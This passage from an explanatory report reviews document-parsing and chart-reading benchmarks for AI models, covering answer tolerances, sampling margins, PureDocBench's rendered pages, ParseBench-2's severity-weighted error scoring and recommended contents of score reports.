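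In one task, the model must read the median height of a four-year-old girl from a growth chart, to the nearest half centimetre. The answer is 101.0 cm, with an accepted range of 100 to 101 cm. A model that followed the right curve but answered 101.5 got no credit. Under ChartQA's 5% tolerance, anything from about 96 to 106 cm would have counted as correct, which is far too loose for a chart with fine gridlines. Of the 100 answers, 51 have at least one accepted range, 25 are exact numbers and 24 are names, sets or rankings. An answer with several parts earns credit only if every part is right.

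In July 2026, 30 configurations of 18 models scored between 9.0% and 45.0% without tools, with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting scoring best. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached 73.4% four months later. Garre and colleagues found that models often chose the right curve and formula but misread a value. On one flow diagram, every model found the largest flow into a sector but missed three thinner ones beside it.

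The published margin for the top score is ±1.1 points, but it seems to reflect only the variation between 20 attempts at the same tasks. A different set of 100 charts could give a quite different score. The margin from the choice of tasks would be nearly 10 points if a model either always or never solved each task, and it is somewhat smaller in practice because models solve some tasks only some of the time. Outsiders also can't check the worked solutions because the release leaves them out.

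### PureDocBench: pages made from known source

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduced PureDocBench, a benchmark of 1,475 documents that language models wrote in HTML. The researchers rendered the documents as images and took the reference text, tables, formulas and reading order from the same HTML, whereas benchmark builders usually collect pages and transcribe them.

This method removes the errors people make when they transcribe a page, such as copying a number from the wrong row. The reference answers can still contain errors because a language model helped extract them from the code, so the researchers added automatic checks and several rounds of human review. The method also makes it easy to produce new pages if the old ones leak into training data.

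Each page comes in a clean version, a digitally damaged version and a "real" version, such as a photograph of a printout or a compressed screenshot. All three share a reference, so a drop in score between versions comes from the image rather than harder content. The table shows six of the 58 models tested.

| Model | Clean | Digital damage | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | 87.2 | 79.4 | 69.1 |
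| GLM-5.3-Flash | 83.0 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| OvisOCR2 | 81.5 | 77.3 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 80.0 | 79.1 | 75.7 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 75.9 | 71.8 | 62.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0 | 69.3 | 72.0 |

Each of the three versions has a different leader. GLM-5.3-Flash had the best average, 79.69, compared with 63.84 across all 58 models. General-purpose models lost an average of 9.3 points between the clean and real versions, while specialised multi-stage parsers lost 14.2. This supports the suggestion from the tests on photographed receipts that specialised parsers cope less well with poor images. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored two points higher on the real images than on the clean ones. The photographs are very unlikely to have been easier to read, so small differences here may reflect chance or formatting.

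OvisOCR2 scored 96.58 on OmniDocBench but 81.5 on PureDocBench's clean pages, under largely the same measures. PureDocBench's pages may be harder, its references may follow different formatting conventions, or OvisOCR2's training may have suited OmniDocBench unusually well, but poor image quality can't explain the gap.

PureDocBench can't replace tests on authentic documents. Its pages are rendered from code, with little handwriting and no real historical books, and they may be more regular than the forms and letters that offices receive. Reviewers also found 83 photographs that were too hard to read to check against the reference. Excluding them raised scores on the real images by an average of 2.3 points across 51 models, but no model moved more than two places in the ranking.

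### ParseBench-2: errors weighted by severity

On one PureDocBench page, GLM-OCR changed a total from $426,370.00 to $420,370.00. Edit distance treats this as one wrong character, although it is a $6,000 mistake. Doulcet and colleagues designed ParseBench-2 so that such errors cost more. They decided how much each kind of error should lower a page's score, then adjusted the scoring software until it came close to those targets:

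- A critical error, such as a wrong amount, must cost at least 10 points out of 100.
- A major error, such as a missing value, must cost at least 5.
- A minor error, such as a typo that leaves the meaning clear, must cost between 1 and 25.
- A harmless change, such as different code for the same table, must cost nothing.

For most kinds of content, ParseBench-2's final score is the lower of two numbers. One measures how much of the page the parser recovered, and the other starts at 100 and falls with each detected error. For example, if a parser recovers 98% of an invoice but gets the total wrong, and that error carries a 15-point penalty, the page scores 85. In a real case, one parser invented a table of percentages, while another preserved the page's content. The first ParseBench gave both outputs 98.6, but ParseBench-2 gave 58.7 to the output with the invented table and 100 to the other.

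The benchmark has 4,317 pages and gives equal weight to text, formatting, tables, charts, forms and locating content on the page. In tests with deliberate errors, its formatting score fell by the required amount for 96% of critical errors, compared with 5% for the first ParseBench. But the researchers used the same test cases to develop the scoring, so these figures probably overstate how well it handles new errors. They also set the severity levels by their own judgment, though users who disagree can change the penalties and recalculate the scores without rerunning the parsers.

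Doulcet and colleagues work at LlamaIndex, which makes the parser LlamaParse. LlamaParse scored 90.1, the highest of 44 configurations. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best general-purpose model, with 85.7. Most of LlamaParse's lead over Claude comes from charts, where it scored 92.6 and Claude scored 74.1. Without charts, the averages would be 89.6 and 88.0. Several systems lost points on charts because, by default, they described a chart instead of extracting its data. The overall lead therefore matters little to a buyer who doesn't need chart data.

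### Repair or replace?

Correcting a benchmark makes most sense when the best models still have room to improve on it but many of its reference answers are wrong, as with MMLongBench-Doc. Correction can't help much with DocVQA, which has too few disputed answers for fixing them to spread out the top scores.

A replacement benchmark gives strong models room to improve, but choosing questions that models fail tends to collect faulty ones. Guo measured this effect on ImageNet photographs, 11.1% of which had wrong labels. The rate was 28% among photographs that a single older model got wrong, and 61% among those that all 66 models in one group got wrong. ChartQAPro may have a similar problem, since the DatBench audit removed 17.2% of its items.

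Human checking can offset this effect. ImageNet-A also began with photographs that models got wrong, but people then selected the clear ones. Guo estimated its error rate at about 10%, no higher than ImageNet's. Chartography's three expert reviews should provide similar protection, though nobody outside the project has measured its error rate.

Such careful checking is expensive, which keeps tests small. Chartography could need about 1,050 tasks, each with an author and three reviewers, to reduce its margin of error to three points at a score of 45%. A small, carefully checked test is good for finding out what leading models can't do, but a larger test with a few known errors may be more useful for ranking models a few points apart. Keeping an older test such as CharXiv alongside a newer one preserves a record of progress.

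### What a score report should include

*MaliciousSkillBench* asks every result to identify the benchmark release, the testing procedure, the form of the input, the model and its settings, and the measures used. For a document or chart benchmark, a useful report would include:

- the benchmark's version and split, the number of items, and any items left out
- the exact model version, its reasoning setting and the test date
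- the full prompt, the image resolution, and any tools or extracted text the model received
- the scoring rule, or the name and version of the model judge
- the number of runs, and whether the margin of error covers repeated runs, the choice of items or both
- separate scores for each type of question or page
- scores on both the original and corrected references, where both exist
- who ran the test, and whether they also built the model or edited the benchmark
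- the model's answer to every item, so that others can make paired comparisons and re-mark the answers after a correction
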